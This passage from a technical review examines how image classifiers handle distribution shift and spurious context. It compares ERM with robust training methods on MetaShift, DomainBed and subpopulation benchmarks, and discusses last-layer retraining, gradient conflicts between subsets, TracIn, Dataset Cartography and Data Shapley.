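ERM comes first at the smallest distance in each task, but some other method beats it at the next one, so "moderate" is too generous. At the smallest distance, ERM leads the runner-up by only one image for dogs, one for trucks, three for horses and two for cups.

At the twelve larger distances, IRM is best five times, CORAL and CDANN three times each, and GroupDRO once. ERM never comes first, but if all five methods were equally good and their order were random, there would still be about a 7% chance of this. IRM beats ERM at eleven of the twelve distances, which is better evidence of a real difference. For trucks and horses, ERM is always above 50%, so guessing can't explain the gains, though a general preference for the tested class could.

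*Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (2022), which Liang and Zou co-wrote, repeated the cat-and-dog task at the same four distances with a larger network, ResNet-50. The test set had 306 dogs and 235 cats, all pictured with shelves, and the score was the model's accuracy on the animal it recognised less well. ERM scored 80.1%, 68.4%, 52.1% and 33.2%. The decline is therefore not limited to ResNet-18 or to test sets of only dogs.

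The other methods largely lost their advantage over ERM. In this test, IRM never beat ERM, and GroupDRO beat ERM by at most one point. CORAL's result changed most. At a distance of 1.12, it was the best method in the original test, 12 points ahead of ERM, but the worst of nine methods in the new test, with an accuracy of 47.6% compared with 52.1% for ERM. Both accuracies are averages over three runs, with standard deviations of 1.9 points for CORAL and 0.4 for ERM.

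The paper's own method, LISA, combines training images that have the same label but come from different domains. In this task, it pastes part of one image into another, such as part of a photograph of a dog on a surfboard into one of a dog on a boat. LISA had the highest accuracy at all four distances, but at the largest it reached only 37.5%, about three percentage points more than the next-best method.

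These results support Liang and Zou's view that no method wins consistently, but they cast doubt on the claim that the methods usually beat ERM when the shift is large. The methods might do better with different settings. For IRM's penalty weight, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz search values from 0.1 to 100,000 instead of relying on the default of 100. They also argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

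### When exceptions become rare

Liang and Zou's other experiments test subpopulation shift. In the training images, most cats are indoors and most dogs are outdoors. The exceptions, cats outdoors and dogs indoors, make up 12%, 6% or 1% of the 1,700 training images (204, 102 or 17). The test set has 144 images from each of the four groups.

Liang and Zou also built a ten-class version and a cat-and-dog version from COCO, which has 3,000 training images. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent.

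| Version | Exceptions in training | ERM | IRM | GroupDRO | CORAL | CDANN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift, two classes | 12% | 71.5 | 72.9 | 70.1 | 66.7 | 75.0 |
| | 6% | 70.1 | 71.5 | 71.5 | 69.4 | 70.1 |
| | 1% | 56.2 | 52.8 | 57.6 | 59.7 | 62.5 |
| MetaShift, ten classes | 12% | 64.6 | 61.4 | 63.0 | 61.4 | 68.5 |
| | 6% | 63.8 | 54.3 | 66.9 | 54.3 | 59.1 |
| | 1% | 33.9 | 44.3 | 52.0 | 38.6 | 56.7 |
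| COCO, two classes | 13% | 72.2 | 76.5 | 73.0 | 80.9 | 79.4 |
| | 7% | 69.8 | 67.2 | 66.7 | 69.5 | 69.0 |
| | 1% | 45.2 | 45.8 | 50.0 | 56.5 | 52.7 |

In the two-class version of MetaShift, ERM loses only 1.4 points when the number of exceptions is halved from 204 to 102, but another 13.9 points when it is reduced to 17. ERM's average accuracy falls much less over the whole range, from 84.0% to 75.9%. The other two versions also show a small drop at first and a drop of 25 to 30 points at the end.

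The number of exceptions does not explain the differences between datasets. At 1%, the COCO version has 30 exceptions, almost twice as many as MetaShift, but ERM's worst-group accuracy is 11 points lower on it. The two tasks define indoors and outdoors differently, because Liang and Zou had to infer the setting of the COCO images from the objects in them.

With 1% exceptions, CDANN beats ERM by 6.3 points in the two-class MetaShift version, but that is only nine test images and could easily be chance. In the ten-class version, the lead is 22.8 points, much too large to come from the choice of test images alone. GroupDRO, CORAL and CDANN all beat ERM at 1% in all three versions. Liang and Zou are right that no single method is always best, but their conclusion understates the evidence that some of these methods help when exceptions are very rare.

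The three versions are not independent tests, however. The two MetaShift versions use the same cats and dogs, and Visual Genome's photographs come from COCO, so some images may appear in both datasets. The advantage also disappears at 6% or 7%. CDANN ties with ERM in one version and does worse in the other two.

The way DomainBed samples training images may also have affected these comparisons. It takes one batch from each domain at every step, so images from a small domain count for more than they would in ordinary training. Liang and Zou point out that DomainBed does this for ERM too, which may make its version of ERM a stronger competitor than plain ERM.

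The choice of domains also determines which examples GroupDRO can give more weight. MetaShift's example commands for this experiment use two domains, although the data contain four groups. If the domains are indoors and outdoors, exceptions make up the same share of both, so giving one domain more weight does not increase the overall weight of exceptions. With the four groups as domains, GroupDRO could raise the weight of dogs indoors.

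## Do training methods designed for robustness do better than ordinary training?

Liang and Zou compared five methods with default settings on one collection of images. Larger studies that tuned every method and used many datasets have since found that specialised methods can clearly beat ordinary training (ERM) when the proportions of the groups change, but usually gain little when the test contexts are new. Recent methods that generate images with other backgrounds do better on new contexts, though they rely on image generators that were probably trained on similar scenes.

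### DomainBed: tuning ERM as carefully as its rivals

If researchers tune their own method well and ERM badly, their method will look better than it is. To prevent this, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used DomainBed to compare ERM with eight other methods under equal conditions. The seven datasets were two sets of altered handwritten digits, four sets of images that differ in style or source, and the camera-trap photographs of Terra Incognita. They trained on all but one of a dataset's domains and tested on the remaining one. They tried 20 random choices of settings for each method and ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

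Every method also needed a rule for choosing among its 20 models without images from the test domain. The simplest rule is to choose the model with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the training domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also tried choosing the model by its accuracy on images from the test domain, which is not a fair test but shows how much a better rule could improve accuracy. The table gives accuracy in per cent for ERM and the four methods that Liang and Zou tested.

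| Method | All datasets, chosen on training domains | Terra Incognita, chosen on training domains | All datasets, chosen on test domain | Terra Incognita, chosen on test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 47.2 | 68.9 | 52.7 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 47.9 | 69.2 | 50.9 |
| GroupDRO | 65.5 | 47.0 | 68.4 | 53.1 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 46.4 | 69.1 | 52.6 |
| CDANN | 66.1 | 47.6 | 68.7 | 51.0 |

No method beat the average accuracy of ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimization (ERM), by more than one percentage point under any model selection rule. ERM also beat the best published results on four of the datasets, by 0.8 to 2.0 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute ERM's results to a larger network, random changes to the training images and careful tuning, and they note that these might improve the other methods too.

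On the camera-trap images, how the settings were chosen mattered more than which training method was used. Using images from the test location to choose the settings raised ERM's accuracy by 5.5 points. With the ordinary selection rule, the best of the eight other methods beat ERM by only 2.1 points.

Selecting models by their accuracy on the training domains can hide a method's strengths. In one digit dataset, the link between a digit's colour and its label changes from domain to domain. When models were selected by their accuracy on the test domain, invariant risk minimization (IRM) scored 70.2% and ordinary training (ERM) scored 58.5%. When they were selected on the training domains, both methods scored about 52%, because models that use colour do better on those domains.

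Information about the test domain can also leak into a comparison by accident, for example if researchers narrow the range of settings after seeing test results. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that choosing settings separately for each test context raised accuracy by 1.3 points in one test on NICO++. A lead of about one point could therefore come from leaked information alone.

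Newer methods have gained a little on these datasets. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports average accuracies on four of them of 59.8% for ERM and 61.9% for SAGM, a newer method. Replacing ResNet-50 with a small transformer, another type of network, also raises ERM's average to 61.9%, but this change does not help on every dataset. On the camera traps, it lowered ERM's accuracy from 47.2% to 42.0%, while the best of the newer methods reached 49.5%.

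*High-Rate Mixout* (2025) reports that combining several trained models also helps, but each combination tested used 18 models. Other gains depend on how much of the network researchers train. The method in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) was the most accurate on three DomainBed datasets. But when the researchers fine-tuned the whole network and tested it on photographs from one of those datasets, the method scored 95.0% and ERM scored 95.1%. Photographs resemble the images in ImageNet, so pretraining may have left little room for improvement.

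### Twenty methods on twelve datasets

DomainBed tests methods on new domains. Yang and colleagues instead studied subpopulation shift, which they define broadly, by testing 20 methods on 12 datasets of photographs, text, medical notes and chest X-rays. For each method, they tried 16 random choices of settings, then retrained with the best choice using three random seeds. They trained over 10,000 models in total.

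In the hardest version of the test, neither the training data nor the validation data had labels for the context, so methods that normally balance groups balanced classes instead. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent for ERM and four other methods. CelebA contains photographs of faces, and CheXpert contains chest X-rays.

| Dataset | ERM | GroupDRO | CRT | ReWeightCRT | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
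| Waterbirds | 69.1 | 73.1 | 76.3 | 76.3 | 89.0 |
| CelebA | 57.6 | 68.3 | 69.6 | 70.7 | 73.7 |
| CheXpert | 41.7 | 74.7 | 74.6 | 75.1 | 75.8 |
| MetaShift, cats and dogs | 82.1 | 83.1 | 83.1 | 85.1 | 81.4 |
| ImageNet objects on new backgrounds | 76.8 | 76.4 | 78.2 | 77.5 | 74.4 |
| NICO++ | 35.0 | 31.1 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 38.0 |
| Average of all 12 datasets | 59.9 | 64.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 | 66.2 |

DFR's average is 6.3 points above ERM's, but the whole gain comes from Waterbirds, CelebA and two sets of chest X-rays. On the other eight datasets, DFR is about half a point worse than ERM on average. On MetaShift, even the best method, ReWeightCRT, gains only three points.

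Four of the specialised methods had a lower average than ERM. The lowest, at 52.9%, was LfF, which first trains a biased model and then uses its mistakes to choose which examples to emphasise when training a second model.

### Retraining only the last layer

DFR, CRT and ReWeightCRT have the three highest averages, and all three train the last layer of the network separately. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of features, and the last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to score each class. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed deep feature reweighting (DFR), which works as follows:

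1. Train the whole network with ERM.
2. Keep all the layers except the last one fixed.
3. Take a small set of images that the network did not train on, with equal numbers from each group.
4. Compute the features of these images and fit a new last layer to them with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a label from a weighted sum.

Classifier retraining (CRT) also fits a new last layer but uses the original training images, sampled so that each class is equally common. ReWeightCRT gives images from rarer classes more weight instead.

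The earlier two-feature model, which misclassified the exceptions when they were rare, shows why step 4 can work. Exceptions make up half of a balanced set, so the average push on the context weight is 2(1 − 2 × 0.5) = 0. The new last layer therefore gives the context no weight and classifies every image correctly.

Retraining only the last layer requires the fixed layers to have learned the core features. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this on Waterbirds by replacing the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. An ordinarily trained network's worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% on the original test images to 93.7% on the grey ones. For a network trained without any images of waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, it rose from 38.4% to 94.0%. Both networks had learned to recognise the birds almost as well as one trained on balanced backgrounds (94.7%), but their last layers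 gave too much weight to the background.

These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which may explain their good features. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested networks without pretraining, on images made of two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half, which defined the label, showed another digit, a garment, or a car or truck. When the top half always matched the label in training, the networks misclassified every mismatched test image in the worst group. A new last layer could still recover the label from the features for digits and garments, but not reliably for cars and trucks. When 1% of the training images were exceptions to the match, a new last layer worked for all three.

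DFR normally needs "a small dataset unaffected by spurious features" (*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, 2023), but it reached 89.0% on Waterbirds without group labels. This is probably because of the validation set, which has 467 land birds on land and 466 on water, and 133 water birds on each background, according to the counts in *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026). Balancing the classes in this set therefore also balances the groups.

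CRT, which uses the unbalanced training images, reached only 76.3%. Without Waterbirds, CRT's average is about one point higher than DFR's. Users whose validation images have the same bias as their training images are unlikely to match DFR's result on Waterbirds.

### Which shifts rebalancing can correct

Yang and colleagues separately rebalanced the data for the last layer and for the feature layers to find out where the gains come from. The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy compared with ERM, in percentage points.

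| Main type of shift | Rebalancing the last layer | Rebalancing the feature layers |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | +8.1 | −0.3 |
| Class imbalance | +11.9 | −0.2 |
| Attribute imbalance | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| Attribute generalisation | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Under the first two types of shift, a network can have good features but combine them badly, and training a new last layer can correct this. Under attribute imbalance, the network may have poor features for the rare examples. A new last layer cannot add the missing features, but showing the rare examples more often while the network learns its features helps slightly. This is not possible under attribute generalisation, because the training data contains no examples of the new context.

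The 8.1-point gain for spurious correlation may come partly from correcting class imbalance. Yang and colleagues balance groups when they have group labels, and balance classes when they don't. If half of the training animals are already cats, balancing the classes changes nothing, even if being indoors strongly predicts "cat". The classes are unequal in Waterbirds and CelebA but not in the MetaShift task, where the gains are much smaller.

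The results for contexts absent from training are also less precise than they look. On NICO++, several methods scored exactly 25.0% or 33.3% in all three runs, which suggests that the worst group has only a few test images. The test with ImageNet objects on new backgrounds is more informative, and the best method gained 1.4 points on it.

### Choosing a model without group labels

Accuracy on the worst group can rise and fall during training, so the stopping point matters. Yang and colleagues compared several rules for choosing it without knowing the groups. The table shows how many points of worst-group accuracy each rule loses compared with the best possible choice.

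| Choose the model with the highest | Average of six datasets | CheXpert | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on its worst class | 1.8 | 0.4 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| Average of the class accuracies | 2.7 | 1.3 | 4.4 | 1.7 |
| Overall accuracy | 15.0 | 30.9 | 18.6 | 1.9 |

Overall accuracy is a bad guide for CheXpert and CelebA because a model can score well while performing poorly on the rarer class. Worst-class accuracy reveals this problem and takes no extra computation, so anyone whose data has classes of unequal size has good reason to use it.

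The rule makes little difference on MetaShift, and the earlier example of 1,000 cats and dogs shows why. The model in that example classified 94.2% of all cats and 93.2% of all dogs correctly, so its worst-class accuracy was 93.2% despite its failure on dogs indoors. Finding this kind of failure still requires labels for the context.

### Higher worst-group accuracy can mean more false alarms

Worst-group accuracy doesn't measure a model's precision for a class, which is how often the model is right when it predicts that class. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision on the class where precision was worst.

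Suppose 100 of 1,000 X-rays show a disease. One model finds 60 of these cases and gives 40 false alarms, so its precision is 60%. After rebalancing, it finds 90 cases but gives 160 false alarms. Its accuracy on its worse class rises from 60% (diseased X-rays) to 82% (healthy ones), but its precision falls to 90 / 250 = 36%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a missed case does compared with a false alarm.

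Training for robustness can lower average accuracy. On CelebA, Luo and colleagues' method raised worst-group accuracy from 44.6% to 85.7% but lowered average accuracy from 95.5% to 90.1%.

### Discouraging the use of context in the embedding

Some newer methods change the features instead of reweighting examples. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, start by averaging the embeddings of each group. The difference between cats indoors and cats outdoors gives a spurious direction, because only the context differs. The difference between cats indoors and dogs indoors gives a core direction. Their method, SCER, then adds this term to the loss:

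λ_s S − λ_c C

S measures how strongly the last layer relies on the spurious direction, and C measures how strongly it relies on the core direction. The two λ values set the strength of each part. In Park and colleagues' theorem, the worst-group error is usually Φ((S − C) / 2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If C is 3, reducing S from 1 to 0 lowers the error from 16% to 7%.

SCER needs group labels, which also help older methods. GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy on CelebA is 89.0% with the labels and 68.3% without them. On Waterbirds, SCER reached 91.2% and GroupDRO 78.6%. On Yang and colleagues' MetaShift task, SCER's lead was only 1.1 points (86.7% against 85.6%), about as large as the variation between runs.

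Park and colleagues also removed one group from the training data in a set of coloured digits. On the worst group, ERM then scored 9.7%, GroupDRO 44.1% and SCER 59.6%. This is a large gain, but training lacked only one combination of colour and label. It still included both colours and both labels, so SCER could estimate the effect of colour from the other class. If a context never appears in training, SCER can't compute its direction because it has no group average for that context.

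Robust methods can also fail if the images within a group change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested PDE, which starts with balanced data and gradually adds the rest. PDE did very well on the original CelebA test, but its worst-group accuracy fell by about 34.7% when the images in the minority group changed.

### New domains in video, sound and text

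*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison similar to DomainBed's for models that combine several kinds of data, such as video and sound. Its benchmark, MMDG-Bench, compares ERM with eight specialised methods on six datasets. The researchers trained 7,402 networks, including some on data from the test domain to show what accuracy was achievable. The last column shows how far the best method closed the accuracy gap between ERM and the networks trained on test-domain data.

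| Task | New domain | ERM | Best specialised method | Trained on test domain | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising kitchen actions | Another kitchen | 59.8% | 64.9% | 71.1% | 45% |
| Recognising other actions | Humans, animals or cartoons | 68.9% | 71.0% | 92.8% | 8% |
| Diagnosing motor faults | Another operating condition | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% | 28% |
| Judging sentiment | Another dataset | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% | 10% |

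Dong and colleagues conclude that the gains over ERM are marginal and that no method is always best. The gains are marginal on the second and fourth tasks, but larger on the other two. Picking the best of eight methods after the test exaggerates the gains. Even so, three methods (MOOSA, CMRF and JAT) beat ERM in all ten average accuracies that Dong and colleagues report for training on several domains, which would be unlikely if these methods had no real advantage.

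The larger gains came when the surroundings or operating conditions changed. With only four tasks, this may be a coincidence. The best method is also hard to predict, since MBCD, which did best on the kitchens in this table, did worst of all nine on motor faults, below ERM.

### Generating photographs with other backgrounds

If a context has no training images, an image generator can create some. In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) cut the animal out of each training photograph and used a generator to create four new backgrounds around it. They trained the network to give the same animal similar embeddings on different backgrounds, then trained it to classify the images, first with equal weight on each group and then with GroupDRO.

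The embedding step adds to the benefit of the new images. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 92.5% with the full method, 89.6% without the embedding step, and 87.7% without the period of equal weights.

Luo and colleagues' method, SAGE, does not need anyone to name the contexts. It sorts the images of each class into clusters using embeddings from CLIP, a network trained on images and captions. It fine-tunes an image generator to imitate each cluster, then generates more images for the rare clusters. A network trains on both the real and generated images. SAGE also generates a second, balanced set of images and uses it to retrain the network's last layer, as in DFR.

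Both papers used the same MetaShift test as *HSFM*, in which cats and dogs appear in front of shelves. The table gives each method's accuracy on whichever animal it recognised less well.

| Method | What it uses besides the training images and their class labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | Nothing | 61.3% and 64.2% |
| GroupDRO | Context labels | 67.1% |
| DFR | Validation images | 72.8% |
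| SAGE | CLIP and an image generator | 79.1% |
| Yadav and colleagues | Context labels, descriptions of backgrounds and an image generator | 81.7% |

ERM has two results because Yadav and colleagues and Luo and colleagues each trained it separately. The test has only 460 images, so the 2.6-point lead of one new method over the other could be chance, but their gains of 15 to 20 points over ERM are too large to be chance.

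SAGE's result is stronger evidence than DFR's about contexts absent from training, because SAGE uses none of this task's 81 validation images. All of these images show shelves, so DFR learns from the test context when it retrains its last layer on them. SAGE's gain depends on which images it generates. Adding ordinary generated pictures of cats and dogs raised ERM's accuracy by only 1.4 points on this task and lowered it by 2.7 points on Waterbirds. Adding images aimed at the rare clusters raised it by 6.1 points on this task and 4.3 points on Waterbirds.

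Yadav and colleagues excluded shelves from their descriptions but asked for dogs in bedrooms and living rooms, which breaks the misleading link between indoor scenes and cats. A user who didn't know about this link might have chosen less helpful backgrounds. In a second test, with foxes and wolves in autumn scenes and dim light, their method scored 87.4%, DFR 87.3% and ERM 74.9%. The validation images again came from the test contexts, which may explain why DFR did so well.

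Generated images therefore do help in contexts absent from the training set, at least for common animals. But the generators were trained on huge collections of images, which almost certainly include cats and dogs in front of shelves. Luo and colleagues also tested SAGE on photographs of skin lesions, which the generator's training data probably covered less well. They measured the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 50% for guessing. ERM scored 38.9%, the best earlier method 55.1% and SAGE 57.8%.

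## How do subsets reveal conflicts in the training data?

To rebalance a dataset or add generated images effectively, one has to know how training on one group of images affects the model's performance on another. MetaShift's tags make this measurable, and Liang and Zou used them to look for training conflicts, cases where a training step on one subset raises the loss on another.

Fort, Nowak and colleagues (*Stiffness*, 2019) had already measured how a small training step on one image changes the loss on another, and averaged the results for each pair of classes. They trained one network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Steps on one class reduced the loss on related classes more than on unrelated ones, although the training labels contained no information about which classes were related. MetaShift allows a finer division because it also splits each class by context.

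### Recording the effect of each training step

Liang and Zou sampled 48 subsets of cats and dogs. They trained on 26 of them, with 50 images from each, and kept the other 22 for testing on new contexts. They also set aside some images from the 26 training subsets, which gave 48 validation subsets in total. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train on one batch of images and note which subsets the images come from.
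2. Compute the loss on each validation subset and record how much it has changed.
3. Repeat this for every batch.
4. For each validation subset, fit a linear regression that predicts the change in loss from the training subsets in the batch.

The regression is necessary because each batch mixes many subsets. With 32 images per batch, the size Liang and Zou used in their other experiments, each training subset supplies only 1.2 images on average. A single step can't isolate the effect of one subset, so the regression estimates it from many steps with different mixtures.

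The result is a grid of 26 × 48 = 1,248 coefficients, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. A positive coefficient means that training on one subset improves performance on the other, and a negative one indicates a conflict.

### What a coefficient estimates

The gradient gᵢ of subset i is the direction in which its loss rises fastest as the weights change. With a learning rate of η, a step on subset i changes the weights by −ηgᵢ. If the step is small, the loss on subset j changes by approximately

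ΔLⱼ ≈ −η gᵢ · gⱼ

The inner product gᵢ · gⱼ multiplies the matching components of the two gradients and adds up the results. If it is positive, the gradients point in broadly the same direction, and a step on subset i lowers the loss on both subsets. If it is negative, that step raises the loss on subset j.

For a batch of B images with nᵢ from subset i, the effects add up:

ΔLⱼ ≈ −(η / B) Σᵢ nᵢ gᵢ · gⱼ

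Regressing the change in loss on the counts nᵢ therefore estimates these inner products, averaged over the training run. Liang and Zou's coefficients have the opposite sign to the change in loss, so they have the same sign as the inner products.

The earlier two-feature model shows how a conflict arises. Its core feature is ±1 for cats and dogs, and its context feature is ±2 for indoors and outdoors. When both weights are zero and the loss is the logistic loss ln(1 + exp(−ys)), the gradient for an image is −½(yx₁, yx₂).

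| Subset | Gradient | Inner product with indoor cats |
|---|---|---|
| Indoor cats | (−0.5, −1) | +1.25 |
| Outdoor dogs | (−0.5, −1) | +1.25 |
| Indoor dogs | (−0.5, +1) | −0.75 |
| Outdoor cats | (−0.5, +1) | −0.75 |

With a learning rate of 0.1, the formula predicts that a step on indoor cats raises the loss on indoor dogs by 0.075. The exact increase is 0.078, from 0.693 to 0.771. The same step lowers the loss on outdoor dogs because it teaches the model to classify by location, which gives the right answer for outdoor dogs.

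A conflict can still be useful. The gradients of indoor cats and indoor dogs add up to (−1, 0) because their context parts cancel, leaving only the core parts. A step on both subsets therefore raises only the core weight, which lowers the loss on all four groups. Indoor cats and outdoor dogs do not conflict, but their gradients add up to (−1, −2), so a step on both strengthens the shortcut. A lack of conflict can therefore mean that the shortcut works for every training image.

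### Which subsets conflicted

Liang and Zou found severe conflicts between indoor cats and indoor dogs, as in the two-feature model. They attribute these conflicts to the shared indoor setting. The effects of the training subsets on cat(television) also looked like the reverse of their effects on dog(television). Training on dog(truck) conflicted with all the other dog subsets. Outdoor and indoor dogs also conflict in the two-feature model, where their inner product is −0.75.

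The result for dog(animal), a held-out subset of mostly outdoor photographs, is harder to explain. Performance on it improved most with training on indoor dogs, such as dog(sheet), not outdoor dogs, such as dog(truck). Liang and Zou suggest that conflicts might force the model to learn features that work in other contexts. But in the two-feature model, a training step on indoor dogs alone raises the loss on outdoor dogs. The loss falls only if the step also includes indoor cats.

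A real network may gain from indoor dogs because it also learns the features themselves. Photographs of dogs on sheets could improve its recognition of a dog's shape in any setting. A simpler possibility is that any training step on dogs makes the network more likely to answer "dog", which lowers the loss on all dogs without improving recognition. The results for dog(truck) are evidence against this, since training on that subset worsened the network's performance on the other dog subsets.

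Two subsets, cat(faucet) and dog(frisbee), had little effect on the others. Liang and Zou suspected that they were too easy, so they removed both from training and tested the model on them. It was right on 98.1% of the cats with faucets and 96.6% of the dogs with frisbees.

Images that already have high scores hardly affect the weights. If the weights in the two-feature model are (2, 1), the model gives an indoor cat a score of 4 and a 98% probability of being a cat. The inner product of its gradient with an indoor dog's is then −0.03 instead of −0.75.

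The model could still reach high accuracy on both subsets without recognising the animals, because a bathroom may suggest a cat and a park may suggest a dog. Dogs next to faucets and cats next to frisbees would be a better test.

### From one step to a finished model

If the batches are random, as is usual in training, the coefficients are reasonable evidence about the effect of a single step but weaker evidence about what causes that effect. Dogs on sheets may also be closer to the camera or more often asleep, and the tag's coefficient includes the effects of these differences too.

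The data are also sparse for estimating 1,248 coefficients, since each training subset has only 50 images. Liang and Zou report no error bars, and about 62 coefficients would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance even if no subset affected another. The conflict between indoor cats and indoor dogs covers many pairs of subsets, so it is more trustworthy than the result for dog(truck), which depends on one set of 50 images.

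A subset that helps can still have a negative coefficient. Suppose three training subsets all lower the loss on a fourth, by 3, 2 and 1 units per image. If the batch size is fixed, more images from one subset mean fewer from the others, so a regression with a constant term can recover only the differences between the subsets, for example as +1, 0 and −1. The third subset would then look like a source of conflict although it lowers the loss. Liang and Zou do not say whether their regression had a constant term.

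Averaging over the whole run hides changes during training. Fort and colleagues found that training steps on one class at first helped only that class, later helped other classes too, and lost both effects once the network began to overfit. The coefficients also match the inner products only roughly if Liang and Zou used Adam here, as they did in their other experiments. Adam rescales the change to each weight and averages the gradients of recent steps, so each change in loss would depend partly on earlier batches.

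Testing whether conflicts help a model generalise would require a different experiment, in which one model trains with the conflicting subsets and another without them. The earlier test with dogs and shelves comes close, since accuracy fell sharply when the training dogs were outdoors instead of indoors. This supports training on both animals indoors if the test is indoors, but doesn't show that indoor dogs help a model recognise outdoor dogs.

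### Tracing the influence of single examples

The inner product of gradients can also score individual images, without any tags. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, propose a method called TracIn, which measures how much a training image z has lowered the loss on a test image z′. The score adds up

η g(z) · g(z′)

over all the steps that used z, divided by the batch size. For a network that reads handwritten digits, the changes in loss that this approximation predicted for single steps had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes.

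Repeating this for every step of a long training run is impractical, so the usual version of TracIn uses a few saved copies of the network. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that this can make the estimates less accurate. Garima and colleagues found that one copy from the middle of training was more informative than the final copy, because the gradients are small by the end.

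TracIn is good at finding wrong labels. Garima and colleagues changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and used TracIn to rank the images by how much training on each one affected the model's loss on that same image. The top fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for two other methods.

Both useful exceptions and wrong labels can produce a negative score between two images. In the two-feature model, an outdoor dog labeled "cat" has a gradient of (0.5, 1) and an inner product with indoor cats of −1.25. Adding its gradient to an indoor cat's cancels both the core and context parts, so the model learns nothing from the pair. An indoor dog is a useful exception, because the core part remains when its gradient is added to the cat's. Deleting all images with negative scores would remove both the mislabeled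 dog and the useful exception.

Influence functions, an older method, estimate how the loss would change if one removed a training example and trained again. Garima and colleagues point out that this method undervalues examples with near copies, because the model can still learn from the remaining copy. The same problem would affect MetaShift's overlapping subsets. Removing cat(sink) might change the loss little as long as cat(faucet) remained, even if the model had learned a lot from both.

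### Finding ambiguous examples

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, use only a model's predictions. After each pass through the training data, they record the probability the model gives to each example's correct label. The mean of these probabilities is the example's confidence, and their standard deviation is its variability. For example, if the probabilities are 0.2, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8, the confidence is 0.55 and the variability is 0.30.

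Examples with high confidence and low variability are easy for the model. Examples with low confidence and low variability are hard, and many of them turned out to have the wrong label. Examples with high variability are ambiguous. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained language models on different thirds of WinoGrande, a set of sentences with a blank and two possible nouns to fill it. They tested the models on similar sentences from another dataset.

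| Training examples | Accuracy on WinoGrande | Accuracy on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| All | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| Random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| Third with the highest confidence | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Third with the highest variability | 78.7% | 87.6% |

Training on the most ambiguous third of the examples gave better results on the other dataset than training on all of them, though only by 1.6 points. But when Swayamdipta and colleagues used less than about a quarter of the data, training failed with only the most ambiguous examples and worked when they swapped some of these for easy ones. Subsets such as cat(faucet) may therefore matter more than their small coefficients suggest.

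Liang and Zou argue that conflicts between subsets can explain why some examples are hard to learn. Training steps on indoor cats lower the probability of "dog" for an indoor dog, and training steps on indoor dogs raise it again, which could produce high variability in that probability. They did not compute both measures for the same images to test this.

### The value of a subset to the whole dataset

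A conflict between two subsets does not determine whether either is worth including in the training data. *What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) proposes Data Shapley, a measure of a subset's overall value. If the subsets are added to the training data one at a time and the model is retrained after each addition, a subset's value is the gain in performance when it is added, averaged over every possible order. The name comes from Lloyd Shapley's formula in game theory for dividing a joint profit among its contributors.

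Suppose the available subsets for the two-feature model are indoor cats, outdoor dogs and indoor dogs, in equal numbers. Training lasts one step, and the test set contains equal numbers of all four groups, including outdoor cats. A training set with only cats or only dogs is assigned 50% accuracy, since a real classifier trained on it would always name that animal.

| Training subsets | Weights after one step, in proportion | Test accuracy |
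|---|---|---|
| None, or only one kind of animal | – | 50% |
| Indoor cats and outdoor dogs | (1, 2) | 50% |
| Indoor cats and indoor dogs | (1, 0) | 100% |
| All three | (3, 2) | 50% |

The three subsets can be added in six possible orders. Indoor dogs raise accuracy by 50 points in one of them (when only indoor cats came before) and change nothing in the other five, so their value is 50 / 6 = 8.3 points. Indoor cats have the same value. Outdoor dogs lower accuracy by 50 points in the two orders where they come last, so their value is −16.7 points. Indoor dogs and indoor cats conflict with each other even though both are valuable, and outdoor dogs are harmful even though they agree perfectly with indoor cats.

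With more training steps on all three subsets, the model would learn to classify every group correctly, and the value of outdoor dogs would rise to zero. Ghorbani and Zou stress that a value always depends on the training procedure, the measure of performance and the rest of the data.

In one experiment, Ghorbani and Zou used health records from 22 centres in the UK to predict colon cancer. The centre in Nottingham had a clearly negative value. Age was the strongest predictor in the full data, but in Nottingham there was no significant age difference between people who were later diagnosed and people who were not. Ghorbani and Zou suspect that this is why the centre's value was negative.

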